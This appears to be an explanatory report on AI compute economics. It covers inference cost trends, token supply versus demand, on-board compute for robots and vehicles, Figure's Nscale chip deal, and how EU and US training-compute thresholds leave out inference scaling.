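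Fast growth also makes training look like a larger share of spending in annual accounts than it is over a model's lifetime. Suppose a company spends 100 units this year training a model and will spend 100 units serving it next year. If its inference spending quadruples every year, this year's accounts show 100 units for training and only 25 for inference. This may partly explain why Anthropic's inference share was at most 34 percent in the first half of 2026.

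A second complication is deciding what counts as training. In 2024, OpenAI probably spent nearly four times as much on inference as on final training runs, but its inference spending was little more than a third of its spending on all R&D compute. In its argument, Epoch does not say whether experiments count as training. There is a case for including them because they improve models, as more training does. But the formula's exchange rates cover only training itself, so they would no longer strictly apply.

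### What falling prices do to total demand

When a price halves, total spending rises only if use more than doubles. Economists call the extra use that follows an efficiency gain the rebound effect. If the rebound is large enough to raise total consumption, they call it the Jevons paradox, after a 19th-century observation that more efficient use of coal led Britain to burn more of it. Ellis-Mohr and colleagues think inference may follow the same pattern.

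AI prices have fallen quickly. Roodman and Emberson, two Epoch AI researchers whose work Stewart summarises, found that the cost of a fixed level of performance dropped about 47 percent a quarter over three years, or 13-fold a year. That is four times as fast as the cost of DNA sequencing fell. According to Tom's Hardware's *The price of AI is crashing*, they tracked the cost of having a model answer one question from GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice test of graduate-level science, counting only models that scored at least 81.25 percent. The rate depends heavily on the test and the score, and Epoch AI has elsewhere reported declines of between 9-fold and 900-fold a year.

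Spending on running models has risen even though prices have fallen. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's inference bill more than quadrupled between 2024 and 2025. With a 13-fold fall in price, use would have to grow more than 13-fold for spending to rise, but Epoch's best proxies suggest that token volumes grow about 10-fold a year. At those rates, spending would have fallen by about a quarter.

This is probably because few customers stay at a fixed level of performance. When a better model comes out, many of them switch to it and pay more per token than they would for last year's quality. If the industry's inference spending grew about as fast as OpenAI's while tokens grew 10-fold, the average cost per token fell only a little more than twofold. This estimate is rough because it combines one company's costs with other companies' token counts, but it suggests that the 13-fold figure greatly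 overstates the fall in what customers actually pay per token.

The price of a completed task may fall even more slowly, or rise. A GPQA question is a short task, whereas an agent may read a whole code base, try several changes and run tests. If the price per token fell 13-fold but a customer replaced a chat with an agent request that used 15 times as many tokens, the request would cost about 15 percent more than the chat did before. (Cached tokens are cheaper, so the real increase would be smaller.) *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence*, a talk on model testing, notes that reasoning models do better on many tasks when more money is spent running them, while any given level of performance quickly becomes cheaper. A proper test of the rebound effect would track the cost of finished work, including failed attempts and the time people spend checking the results.

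OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents is one sign of a strong rebound. It has recently doubled roughly every month, measured at the prices outside customers pay, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. That pace can't last long, since use would grow about 4,000-fold in a year. Researchers who don't pay for their own tokens may respond more to new capabilities than to prices.

For compute governance, the amount of compute matters more than the amount spent on it, and the two can grow at different rates. Chip performance per dollar has improved by about 49 percent a year since 2023, so constant spending buys about 50 percent more compute each year. Hardware accounts for a factor of about 1.5 in the 13-fold annual fall in cost. Better models, better software and lower profit margins account for the remaining factor of almost 9. A smaller model needs fewer operations per token, so total compute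 rises only if token use grows faster than the operations per token fall. A lower profit margin does not reduce the operations per token, so any extra use it attracts adds to total compute.

### Whether the supply of tokens can keep up

Token use can grow only as fast as the supply of chips allows, unless models need less computing per token. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimates how many tokens the world's newest chips could produce. It assumes that all of Nvidia's GB200 and GB300 chips, about 3.4 million at the end of 2025, ran Kimi K2.6 and that every user received at least 35 tokens a second. Kimi K2.6 is a Chinese open-weight model with a trillion parameters, 32 billion of which are active for each token.

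The calculation compares the time a rack of 72 chips needs for arithmetic with the time it needs to move data. For requests with 8,000 tokens of input and 1,000 of output, reading the prompt takes about 1 millisecond of arithmetic per user and generating the answer takes about half a millisecond. Fetching the parameters from memory 1,000 times takes 869 milliseconds in total, however many users share the rack, and re-reading each user's stored text adds another half a millisecond. Well-designed software does the arithmetic and the data transfer at the same time, so for B users:

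time per batch = the larger of (1.5 × B) and (869 + 0.5 × B) milliseconds

A larger batch makes the rack more productive, up to about 870 users. Beyond that, the rack's arithmetic speed limits its output, so adding users only makes waits longer.

These are ideal figures. When Epoch fitted its model to 111 real test runs, the chips achieved about 65 percent of their peak arithmetic speed and 30 percent of their peak memory bandwidth. After adjusting for this and for a common technique in which a small model drafts tokens for the large one to check, the estimate for a GB200 rack is about 400,000 tokens a second. The estimates for all the chips vary greatly with prompt length.

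| Input and output tokens per request | Kind of use | Output tokens per second |
|---|---|---|
| 8,000 and 1,000 | general | 20 billion |
| 25,000 and 1,000 | typical coding agent | 6 billion |
| 128,000 and 1,000 | long agent session | 500 million |

Making a prompt 16 times as long reduces output 40-fold. If model size and prompt length stay fixed, Epoch expects supply to grow about 3.4-fold a year.

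Demand is harder to estimate. Google processes 1.2 billion tokens a second, but only about 130 million of those would be output if its requests had eight times as much input as output. The research group Exponential View estimates that all providers together process about 5 billion tokens a second, including input. Both totals have grown about 10-fold a year.

As another check, Epoch estimated demand if every software engineer who uses AI daily, about 14 million people, used it as heavily as employees at Meta or Apple. Meta's figures imply about 1 million output tokens per employee per day. Some Apple engineers are reportedly allowed to spend up to $300 a day, enough for about 25 million output tokens from Kimi K2.6. Total demand would be between 200 million and 4 billion output tokens a second. The upper end is generous because it assumes everyone spends the full $300.

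The ranges for supply (0.5 to 20 billion tokens) and demand (0.2 to 4 billion) overlap too much to tell whether a shortage already exists. But if demand grows 10-fold a year and supply 3.4-fold, demand gains on supply by a factor of almost three each year. Even with the highest figure for supply and the lowest for demand, demand would overtake supply in a little over four years. Epoch expects a shortage to raise the price of the largest models and push everyday users towards smaller ones. Anthropic has already reduced customers' quotas at busy times.

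The supply estimate leaves out all other AI chips, which make up about 60 percent of the world's total by peak speed. It also doesn't account for the many Blackwell chips used for training. In addition, it assumes that the model processes all 128,000 tokens of a long prompt from scratch for each answer, whereas real agents mostly reuse cached text. The lowest supply figure is therefore probably too low for agents, although the cached text still takes up memory.

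Li (2026), in *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance*, introduced Epoch's newer measure, the Inference Performance Index, which accounts for memory and communication between chips as well as FLOP/s. As the Russian technology site iXBT explains in *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), the index estimates how many agent requests a chip can serve at once when each has 262,000 tokens of context already in the cache and adds about 1,000 new ones. By this measure a GB300 equals eight H200s, a far larger advantage than it has in peak arithmetic speed.

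In *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, Li applied the index to all the AI chips sold so far and found that capacity for agents grew 4.6-fold between the second quarters of 2025 and 2026, while peak 8-bit computing power grew only 2.6-fold. The 90 percent range for the agent figure is 4.2 to 5.1, so uncertainty about chip sales can't explain the gap. Most of the gap comes from Nvidia's Blackwell generation, which supplied about 73 percent of the agent capacity but only half of the peak computing power. A government that counted chips in H100-equivalents would therefore have greatly underestimated the growth in the world's capacity to run agents.

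The index measures what the hardware could do, and actual performance may be much lower. In a test with a newer model, Kimi K3, GB300 chips achieved about half the predicted throughput. The 4.6-fold growth is also less than half the apparent growth in token demand, though the two are hard to compare because many of the tokens in the demand figures may be cached or come from small models.

Epoch expects capacity to grow more slowly from here. The chips sold in the second quarter of 2026 added 3.3 times as much agent capacity as those sold a year earlier, less than the 4.6-fold growth of the whole stock. The move from the H200 to the GB300 was also an unusually large step, raising agent capacity per chip eightfold. Epoch expects each chip in Nvidia's next platform, Vera Rubin, to provide about 2.2 times the agent capacity of a GB300.

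## How much computing do robots, vehicles and factories need?

Epoch AI's estimates of the world's AI compute cover only chips in data centres. Many robots, cars and factory systems run models on their own AI chips, which is known as edge deployment. So far, robots add little to the total. Makers shipped roughly 35,000 humanoid robots between January 2025 and June 2026. Even if each one carried Nvidia's Jetson Thor, a powerful robot computer, the fleet would have less than 0.1 percent of the capacity operating in data centres at the end of 2025. Cars could add much more because there are so many of them. Robots also create demand in data centres, where companies train and test the models that robots run.

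### Why machines run models on board

A chatbot user can wait a few seconds for an answer, but a robot often keeps moving while its model computes, so the images the model is using go out of date. *VLA-HWBench* (Xu, Tan and colleagues, 2026) gives this as one reason to run the model on or near the robot, along with unreliable wireless connections and private camera footage that cannot leave the site. A car travelling at 30 metres a second moves 3 metres during a delay of a tenth of a second.

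Sending the images to a server can still be faster than processing them on board, because data-centre chips are much faster than a robot's. *How Fast Can I Run My VLA?* (Jiang, Clemons and colleagues, 2026) calculates response times for π0, a widely used robot model with 2.7 billion parameters. The servers in this table use Nvidia's B100, a Blackwell data-centre chip.

| Where the model runs | Connection | Time from image to action |
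|---|---|---|
| On the robot (Jetson Thor) | none | 53 milliseconds |
| Nearby server | Wi-Fi 7 | 8 milliseconds |
| Nearby server | 5G | 28 milliseconds |
| Nearby server | 4G | 73 milliseconds |
| Distant data centre | 4G | 273 milliseconds |

These figures are theoretical best cases. When Jiang and colleagues tested their method against a real program on a consumer graphics card, the program ran at 73 to 83 percent of the predicted speed. The method also assumes a fixed delay for each network, so it ignores dropped connections. A car still has to steer when it loses its signal in a tunnel, which is a better reason for an on-board computer than average response speed. The case is weaker for a robot arm bolted to a factory floor, because it can use a cable.

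Dividing the work between the robot and a server is usually slower than running everything on the robot. The server would interpret the images and the robot would work out the movements, so the robot must first download the server's intermediate results. For π0, the download alone takes 44 milliseconds over Wi-Fi 7.

Cost favours on-board computers mainly for machines in constant use. By Jiang and colleagues' figures, one H100 could run π0 about 162 times a second, enough for 16 robots that each call the model ten times a second. At $2 per chip-hour, each robot's share would be about 12 cents an hour, or $1,100 a year if it never stopped. An on-board computer avoids this charge, but the owner has to buy a chip that sits idle whenever the robot does.

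### From camera images to movements

A vision-language-action (VLA) model takes camera images and an instruction, such as "put the cup in the sink", and produces movements. π0 does this in three steps:

1. A vision encoder with 400 million parameters converts each of three camera images into 256 tokens.
2. A language model with 2 billion parameters processes these 768 image tokens together with about 32 tokens of instruction.
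3. An "action expert" with 300 million parameters starts from random numbers and refines them in ten steps into a sequence of 50 actions. For a robot with two arms, each action consists of 14 numbers, such as the position of each joint.

Engineers call the sequence an action chunk. Chunks allow a slow model to control a fast robot. If the robot carries out 20 actions a second, a chunk of 50 actions lasts 2.5 seconds, and the model has that long to produce the next one. But the robot can't react to anything new while it carries out a chunk. If someone moves the cup, the robot may reach for where it was. Some developers therefore use only the first part of each chunk before calling the model again.

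Other VLA models generate their movements one token at a time, as a chatbot generates text. They need 700 tokens for 50 actions of 14 numbers each. Jiang and colleagues calculate that generating these would take 328 milliseconds on a B100, about 100 times as long as π0 takes.

Xu and colleagues measured how long 18 published models take to run on a Jetson Thor. Every model received the same camera images and instruction from LIBERO, a benchmark in which a simulated robot carries out 20 actions a second. The table shows the times for three of the models without optional speed-ups.

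| Model | Parameters | Actions used per call | Time those actions last | Time per call |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X-VLA | 0.9 billion | 30 | 1.5 seconds | 0.08 seconds |
| GR00T N1.7 (Nvidia) | 3.1 billion | 8 | 0.4 seconds | 0.12 seconds |
| VLA-0 | 3.8 billion | 1 | 0.05 seconds | 6.3 seconds |

VLA-0 is far too slow for this kind of control because it generates 208 tokens per call. Xu and colleagues tested 19 configurations (18 models, one of them in two versions), and only 10 could generate actions as fast as the simulated robot carried them out. The number of steps a model had to perform one after another mattered far more for the time per call than its number of parameters, which explained at most 15 percent of the variation.

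Better software can make these models much faster. Xu and colleagues compiled two models, switched to software written for VLA models and stored the parameters as 4-bit numbers. This reduced the time per call from 119 to 46 milliseconds for GR00T and from 318 to 44 milliseconds for π0.5, a successor to π0 with about 4 billion parameters. *Accelerating VLA Inference with Perturbation Informed Execution* (2026) gives 127 milliseconds for π0.5 on a Jetson Thor and 310 on its predecessor, the Jetson Orin, so a model's reported speed means little without the details of the test.

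Some systems perform two tasks at different speeds. *LiteVLA-H* (2026) describes a model that guides a drone from an on-board Jetson Orin. The model produces a steering command in 51 milliseconds, or about 20 times a second, but takes 150 to 165 milliseconds to describe the scene in sentences. The drone's software therefore prioritizes steering and produces descriptions less often.

### What limits an on-board computer

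Nvidia advertises the Jetson Thor at 2,070 trillion operations a second, assuming 4-bit numbers and a model that lets the chip skip half of the multiplications. Its rate for ordinary 8-bit arithmetic is a quarter as high and can be compared with the H100's (Maheshwari 2025, *Introducing NVIDIA Jetson Thor, the Ultimate Platform for Physical AI*).

| | Jetson Thor (T5000) | H100 |
|---|---|---|
| 8-bit operations per second | 517 trillion | 1,979 trillion |
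| Memory bandwidth (gigabytes per second) | 273 | at most about 4,100 |
| Power | 40–130 watts | about 1,450 watts, with its share of the server |

A Thor therefore counts as 0.26 H100-equivalents, though it has less than a tenth of the H100's memory bandwidth. A cheaper version, the T4000, has the same memory bandwidth as the Thor but 58 percent of its arithmetic speed, and uses at most 70 watts.

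A robot's computer has to run on the same battery that moves the robot. At 130 watts, the computer uses about 1 kilowatt-hour in an eight-hour shift. Nearly all of this turns into heat, which the robot has to get rid of without a data centre's cooling equipment.

As with text generation, memory bandwidth limits how fast the robot can plan its movements. π0's action expert occupies about 0.6 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, and the chip must read all of it in each of the ten refinement steps. At 273 gigabytes per second, each read takes 2.2 milliseconds. The arithmetic for a step takes only about 0.1 milliseconds at the Thor's 16-bit rate of 258 trillion operations per second. Xu and colleagues recommend that designers of such computers prioritize memory bandwidth and a fast ordinary processor over peak AI speed.

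Quantization, which stores the parameters with fewer bits, reduces the data the chip has to fetch. Xu and colleagues found that their two test models ran between 1.3 and 1.8 times faster with 8-bit and 4-bit storage than with 16-bit storage. But when *LoopQ* (2026) compared models on a Thor over ten simulated tasks, quantization never reduced the energy the board used. The measurement included the simulator as well as the model, which would make a small saving hard to see.

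The limits become tighter as models grow. Jiang and colleagues calculate that a Thor could run a 9-billion-parameter version of π0 about four times a second and a 17-billion-parameter version about twice a second. An 81-billion-parameter version would not fit in its memory, but a B100 could run it almost ten times a second. Keeping earlier images in memory also slows the model. A Thor could run the original π0 19 times a second with only the current images, eight times with 100 earlier sets of images, and once or twice with 1,000. If robots need much larger models or long memories, more of their computing will probably move to servers.

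### A million robots

The following calculation is an illustration and does not describe any real fleet. Each robot has a model with 3 billion parameters and processes 500 tokens per call, roughly two camera images. It calls the model ten times a second, day and night. By the rule that a model takes 2N FLOP per token:

- One call takes 2 × 3 billion × 500 = 3 × 10¹² FLOP.
- Ten calls a second take 3 × 10¹³ FLOP/s.
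- A year of continuous use takes about 9.5 × 10²⁰ FLOP.
- A million robots use about 9.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP a year.

That is roughly 900 times the compute used to pre-train Olmo 3, but the robots need relatively few chips. Together they perform 3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP per second. If their chips average 30 percent of peak speed, they need a combined peak of 10²⁰ FLOP per second. An H100 can perform about 990 trillion 16-bit operations per second, half its 8-bit rate, so the fleet would have about 100,000 H100-equivalents. That is 0.6 percent of the 16 million H100-equivalents that Epoch AI thinks may have been operating in data centres at the end of 2025.

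A separate estimate based on Jiang and colleagues' figures gives a similar result. If an H100 can run π0 162 times a second, a million robots each making ten calls a second would need about 62,000 H100s, or about 82,000 if real software reached three-quarters of that ideal speed.

The total is sensitive to the assumptions. Each row below changes one of them.

| Change | FLOP a year for a million robots | H100-equivalents |
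|---|---|---|
| None | 9.5 × 10²⁶ | 100,000 |
| 450 million parameters | 1.4 × 10²⁶ | 15,000 |
| 30 billion parameters | 9.5 × 10²⁷ | 1 million |
| One call every 2.5 seconds | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 4,000 |
| Eight hours of work a day | 3.2 × 10²⁶ | 100,000 |
| A Jetson Thor in every robot | 9.5 × 10²⁶ | 261,000 |

The small model is realistic. SmolVLA, one of the models that Xu and colleagues tested, has 450 million parameters. *TurboVLA* (2026) describes a model that runs 32 times a second on a consumer graphics card, using less than a gigabyte of its memory. The slow rate is realistic too, since a robot that carried out all 50 actions in a chunk at 20 a second would call its model once every 2.5 seconds. A Thor is far from able to run a 30-billion-parameter model ten times a second, so robots that needed this would depend on servers.

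Shorter working hours reduce the number of operations but not the number of on-board chips. A data centre can use the same equipment to serve robots in Asia and then robots in Europe, but an on-board chip is idle when its robot is switched off. Robots with their own chips therefore need more capacity for the same amount of work. Capacity also goes unused in the Thor row, because a Thor is faster than this model requires. It would run at only about 12 percent of its peak 16-bit speed, and the fleet would have 2.6 times the capacity of the basic case.

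### How many robots there are

A million is far more than the number of humanoid robots in use. Counts differ because analysts disagree about what qualifies:

| Period | Who counted | Humanoid robots |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | International Federation of Robotics (IFR) | about 7,000 sold |
| 2025 | Omdia | over 13,000 shipped |
| First half of 2026 | figures reported by TechNode | about 19,100 shipped |
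| First half of 2026 | Counterpoint Research | over 22,000 shipped |

The IFR's figure is the lowest, partly because it leaves out consumer and military robots. The IFR also counts only humanoids that can operate autonomously, according to The Straits Times' *Humanoid robots draw billions in investment, but just 7,000 sales worldwide*. The Omdia count comes from Fortune (2026), and the higher figure for 2026 comes from The Standard's *Global humanoid robot shipments surge 300pc in H1 led by Agibot* (2026). Shipments have nearly quadrupled in a year, according to both counts for 2026. Chinese companies make most of the robots.

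The higher figures for 2025 and 2026 add up to about 35,000 robots. If each had a Thor, together they would have roughly 9,000 H100-equivalents of computing power, about 3 percent as much as Colossus 1, the Memphis data centre that Anthropic agreed to rent.

Many of these robots do little work. Susanne Bieller, the IFR's secretary general, told Reuters that many of the humanoids sold in 2025 went to research institutions and to companies collecting data to improve their models. Carmakers were testing anywhere from one or two to dozens of them. Use may be changing. TechNode (2026) reports that industrial and commercial applications accounted for more than 70 percent of shipments in the first half of 2026, up from about 50 percent a year earlier. But Unitree, the second-largest maker, is still strongest in research and education, according to Counterpoint Research.

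Forecasts of annual robot shipments in 2030 range from about 500,000, in a projection that TechNode reports, to 1.2 million, from Bank of America. IDC's *From Task Execution to Value Creation* (2026) forecasts just over 510,000. If 1.2 million robots shipped in a year, each with a Thor, they would add about 313,000 H100-equivalents. Nvidia sold more than twice that capacity in H100s and H200s alone in the last three months of 2024. About 6 million robots with Thors would equal a tenth of the data-centre capacity operating at the end of 2025, and data-centre capacity has been more than tripling every year.

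### Factories and cars

Factories already have far more conventional robots than humanoids. IFR (2026) counts 5 million industrial robots in operation, with more than 600,000 installed in 2025. Companies also shipped almost 250,000 professional service robots, such as machines that carry goods around warehouses, that year. Putting a Thor in each of the 5 million industrial robots would add up to 1.3 million H100-equivalents, slightly more than Anthropic used at the end of 2025.

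That is an upper limit for today's industrial robots, and their actual use is probably far lower. The standard definition of an industrial robot requires a reprogrammable arm with at least three axes of movement, but not AI. An arm that repeats the same weld all day can follow a fixed program. Demand will depend on how many factories replace such programs with models that respond to camera images.

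Factories can use cameras to inspect products without necessarily moving anything. Suppose a factory ran π0's vision encoder on photographs of its products. Processing an image of 224 by 224 pixels takes 2 × 400 million × 256, or about 2 × 10¹¹ FLOP. A 12-megapixel photograph has about 240 times as many pixels, so processing it piece by piece in full detail would take about 5 × 10¹³ FLOP. At one photograph a second, this would require more computing than the robot in the earlier illustration, and almost a fifth of a Thor's peak 16-bit speed. Shrinking the photograph or checking only part of it would reduce the computing proportionally.

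Process control, such as adjusting the temperature in a chemical plant, can require much less computing. A model that reads a few hundred sensors might have only a million parameters. If it ran a thousand times a second and handled each set of readings as one token, it would use 2 × 10⁹ FLOP/s, or 15,000 times less than the robot. Nvidia nonetheless sells powerful computers for industry. It advertises the IGX Thor at the same speed as the Jetson Thor, and a larger version with a separate graphics card at up to 2.7 times that speed. Intended uses include medical imaging and surgical robots.

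Cars are more likely than robots to add up to a large amount of compute, because carmakers sell tens of millions of them a year. The driver-assistance computer that Tesla introduced in 2019 performs up to 144 trillion 8-bit operations a second, or about 0.07 H100-equivalents. A million cars with this computer have about 73,000 H100-equivalents in total. If 10 million new cars a year came with a computer as fast as a Thor, they would add 2.6 million H100-equivalents a year, 50 percent more than OpenAI used at the end of 2025.

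Private cars spend most of the day parked, though. A car that ran the 3-billion-parameter model from the illustration for one hour a day would perform a twenty-fourth as many operations as the robot that ran it around the clock. A large fleet of cars could therefore hold a lot of computing capacity and use very little of it. Driverless taxis are driven for much more of the day, but there are far fewer of them.

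### The data centres behind the robots

Robots also depend on computing done elsewhere. Before a robot can run a model, a developer has to train the model, usually on recordings of people or robots doing similar tasks. Once robots are in use, the developer can collect footage of their failures, retrain the model and send every robot the new version.

Simulation creates further demand. Developers test models in virtual kitchens and warehouses, where mistakes cause no damage and many copies of a robot can practise at once. Each simulated robot has to run the model as a real one does. Based on Jiang and colleagues' figures, 10,000 simulated robots that each made ten calls a second would need about 600 H100s to run π0, not counting the chips needed to draw the images and calculate the physics. A company with a few hundred real robots could easily run its model far more in simulation than on those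 robots.

The US company Figure, which makes humanoid robots, is the clearest example of this demand. In September 2026, it announced an agreement with the cloud company Nscale for up to 100,000 of Nvidia's next-generation Vera Rubin chips in Barstow, Texas. The first chips are due in the second half of 2027. The agreement starts with a commitment of $3.5 billion of compute, which the companies intend to increase to more than $6 billion. Figure says that data and computing power for training are now the main limits on Helix, the model that controls its robots.

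Even if each Rubin chip were only as powerful as one of today's Blackwell chips, 100,000 of them would provide about 250,000 H100-equivalents of computing power, nearly as much as a million Jetson Thors. Figure shipped at most a few hundred robots in 2025, by Omdia's count. If the company takes all the chips, it will for many years have far more computing power in one data centre than in its robots.

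Figure also says that its data-collection project generates 35 minutes of data every second, or about 18 million hours a year. At one image per second of data and 256 tokens per image, a year of data would be about 17 trillion tokens, three times as many as Olmo 3's pre-training used. But training a 3-billion-parameter model on all of it once would take only about 3 × 10²³ FLOP, or less than $1 million of compute at the costs Denain and Wu assumed for language models. To use $3.5 billion of compute, Figure would need much larger models, more images per second or a lot of experimentation and simulation.

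The whole order may not materialise. Figure had raised only $1.9 billion, according to Koetsier (2026) in *Figure Commits $3.5 Billion To Nvidia-Backed Nscale*. Reports also differ on whether the $3.5 billion is Figure's commitment, as Koetsier describes it, or Nscale's, as Jayaprakash describes it in *AI cloud firm Nscale commits compute worth $3.5 billion*. Nscale is becoming a shareholder in Figure as part of the agreement (Nscale, 2026), and Nvidia has invested in both companies (Dina, 2026, *Nscale Figure deal*). Figure can therefore use money from its suppliers to help pay for the order, so the order is weaker evidence of demand than one paid for by robot sales.

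Figure's order is still large for a robot maker. Mujtaba reports for the hardware site Wccftech that Nscale agreed to supply Microsoft with 130,000 Rubin chips, only 30 percent more than Figure's maximum. But none of Figure's chips will be running before the second half of 2027, so for now this demand is a forecast, as is most of the demand from humanoid robots themselves.

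## What do training-compute thresholds miss once a model is deployed?

The European Union presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The million robots in the earlier illustration would perform about 95 times that much computing a year (9.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP), but none of it would count towards the threshold. The computing a chatbot does to answer its users wouldn't count either.

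A deployed model can be more capable than its training compute suggests. People can often get better results from a finished model by letting it compute for longer, and a developer can pass a large model's abilities on to a small one whose own training took little compute.

### The thresholds in force

The EU's AI Act places duties on the provider of a general-purpose AI model, usually the company that develops it and puts it on the EU market. Every provider must have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data, and most must document the model for regulators and business customers. If the model poses systemic risks, the provider must also test it, reduce those risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft.

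The systemic-risk tier covers models with "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model has these capabilities if its training used more than 10²⁵ FLOP.

The Act sets no compute threshold for general-purpose models as a whole. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give an indicator that a model is general-purpose: it was trained with more than 10²³ FLOP and can generate text or speech, or turn text into images or video. Olmo 3, trained with about 1.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP, is therefore probably a general-purpose model, but it is far below the systemic-risk threshold. The guidelines aren't binding, but the Commission says it will base its enforcement on them.

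Neither threshold alone settles how a model is classified. A model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP only to transcribe speech is not general-purpose, because its task is too narrow. The provider of a model above 10²⁵ FLOP can argue that the model is not among the most advanced, and the Commission can designate a model below 10²⁵ if its capabilities or impact are equivalent.

A company that modifies someone else's model becomes a provider only if the modification takes more than a third of the original training compute, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. Even then, it has to document only its own changes. For Olmo 3, that threshold would be about 3.7 × 10²³ FLOP.

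| Rule | Training compute | Status |
|---|---|---|
| EU, general-purpose model | more than 10²³ FLOP (indicator) | in force |
| EU, presumption of systemic risk | more than 10²⁵ FLOP | in force |
| EU, modified model | more than one-third of the original | in force |
| California, SB 53 | 10²⁶ FLOP | enacted in 2025 |
| US Executive Order 14110 | more than 10²⁶ FLOP | revoked |

Reviewing the EU threshold was among the Commission's priorities for 2026, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). But Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) reported in April that the Commission had not committed to a change, although experts and EU governments had urged one and tens of models were about to cross the threshold. The consolidated text of 27 July 2026, in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51*,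 still sets the threshold at 10²⁵. The Commission can amend it by delegated act, without a new law, and since 2 August 2026 has also been able to fine providers that don't comply.

In the United States, President Biden's executive order required companies to report on models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, until his successor revoked it. California's SB 53 uses the same threshold, as Ord notes, along with a test of the company's revenue. New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. *Position* (Goemans, Altman and colleagues, 2026), a paper by researchers at Google DeepMind and the Centre for the Governance of AI, groups both state laws with the AI Act as rules that focus on how frontier developers build and release models.

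### What counts towards the total

The AI Act counts computation that is meant to improve a model before deployment. The European Commission interprets this broadly, and asks providers to include:

- pre-training and fine-tuning
- the inference that generates private synthetic data, including data that the developer then discards
- the earlier training of any existing model whose parameters the developer builds into the new one

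If a model writes 100 practice answers and the developer trains on the best 10, the compute for all 100 counts. Providers may leave out:

- tests of the finished model
- failed experiments, and research that only teaches the developers something
- the training of a larger model from which the new one learns by distillation
- the training of reward models, which score a model's attempts during reinforcement learning
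- the generation of synthetic data that is publicly accessible

A provider must estimate the model's total training compute before the main training run begins, and the estimate may be off by up to 30 percent. Once the provider knows the model will cross 10²⁵ FLOP, it has two weeks to notify the Commission. Providers must also keep tracking the total after release, because the Commission counts any further training they do toward the same model.

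Training-compute thresholds don't count the compute used to answer users. Suppose a model makes 1,000 attempts at a mathematics problem. The compute counts if the developer uses the attempts to train the model, but not if a customer requests them and keeps the best one, even though the chips do the same work. Olmo 3 would have to write about 160 billion answers of 1,000 tokens each to use 10²⁵ FLOP in inference, and its legal compute total would still be the same as on the day of release.

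*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) compared the EU's AI Act, the revoked US order and the UK's emerging code of practice, and found that none of them imposes a duty tied to inference.

Training-compute thresholds sensibly leave out a model's total inference compute, because that total measures how much people use the model. A model that answers a billion easy questions is no more capable than an identical model that answers ten, and a threshold meant to find capable models shouldn't depend on usage. The objection to current rules concerns the compute spent on a single task.

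### How more inference raises ability

The simplest method is to try again. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each independent attempt, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is:

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

If a model has a 1 percent chance of solving a problem on each independent attempt, 100 attempts give it a 63 percent chance of at least one success, and 1,000 make success nearly certain. But someone has to recognise the right answer, which is easy when the answer is a program that must pass a test and much harder when it is an essay or a medical opinion.

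Without such a check, a system can take a majority vote among its attempts. Ellis-Mohr and colleagues analyse questions with two possible answers. After 101 votes, a model that is right 60 percent of the time per attempt will be right about 98 percent of the time, while one that is right 40 percent of the time falls to about 2 percent, because the vote tends to pick whichever answer the model gives more often. If a model has no chance of solving a problem, repeated attempts won't help, with or without a check. Extra inference therefore raises scores quickly on some tasks, while on others the gains level off.

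Reasoning models instead write out a long chain of intermediate steps before answering, which lets them break up a problem and correct mistakes. Developers use reinforcement learning to train models to do this, so a model's ability to benefit from extra inference depends partly on its training.

Ord argued in October 2025 that using more compute at inference weakens training thresholds. He cites an estimate by Villalobos and Atkinson of Epoch AI that ten times more inference on a task can improve performance as much as 3 to 10 times more pre-training. At that rate, four successive tenfold increases in inference would be equivalent to between 81 and 10,000 times more pre-training. In Ord's example, which falls within this range, a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP uses 10,000 times more inference and performs like one trained with 1,000 times more compute (10²⁷ FLOP).

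Having a model make many attempts at a single task costs very little. If a 32-billion-parameter model makes 10,000 attempts of 1,000 tokens each, it uses 6.4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, which takes about 36 minutes on one H100 running at 30 percent of its peak speed. At $2 an hour, that costs about $1.20, or $12 if limits on memory bandwidth make the chip ten times slower. Doing the same for a billion tasks would cost at least $1.2 billion.

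Heavy inference is thus a poor way to run a mass-market product but quite practical for someone who needs a few very good answers. Ord makes this point about misuse. A person seeking help with a chemical or biological weapon has only a small number of questions, so inference scaling increases the number of models that could be good enough. (A company that needed the extra inference for every task could serve far fewer customers with the same chips.)

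Ord thinks training-compute thresholds still have some use. Performance usually stops improving after inference compute has grown by a few orders of magnitude, and raising that limit takes substantial research. Models above a threshold can also use extra inference compute, so the most capable systems will probably still be those trained with a lot of compute.

### What the measurements show

Early evidence came from OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1, announced in September 2024. In a 2025 article, writers from Epoch AI and Google DeepMind compared it with GPT-4o, an ordinary chat model. o1 scored 77 percent on GPQA Diamond, compared with 48 percent for GPT-4o, and 95 percent on the hardest problems in MATH, a set of competition questions, compared with 50 percent. The writers estimated that the reasoning training used less than 10 percent as much compute as GPT-4o's pre-training, which would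 barely change the total that a threshold measures.

The comparison is between two models that are now old. It assumes that o1 was built on GPT-4o, which is a best guess that OpenAI has not confirmed. The strongest setting of o1 also combined new training with longer reasoning at run time, so the scores do not show how much each contributed.

The same article reports that the Chinese company DeepSeek trained its R1-Zero model by reinforcement learning, using about a fifth as much compute as the base model's pre-training. The model's score on the 2024 edition of AIME, a mathematics competition, rose from 10 to 71 percent. If another company had done this to DeepSeek's base model, it would have stayed below the EU's one-third threshold and so would not have become a provider under the AI Act.

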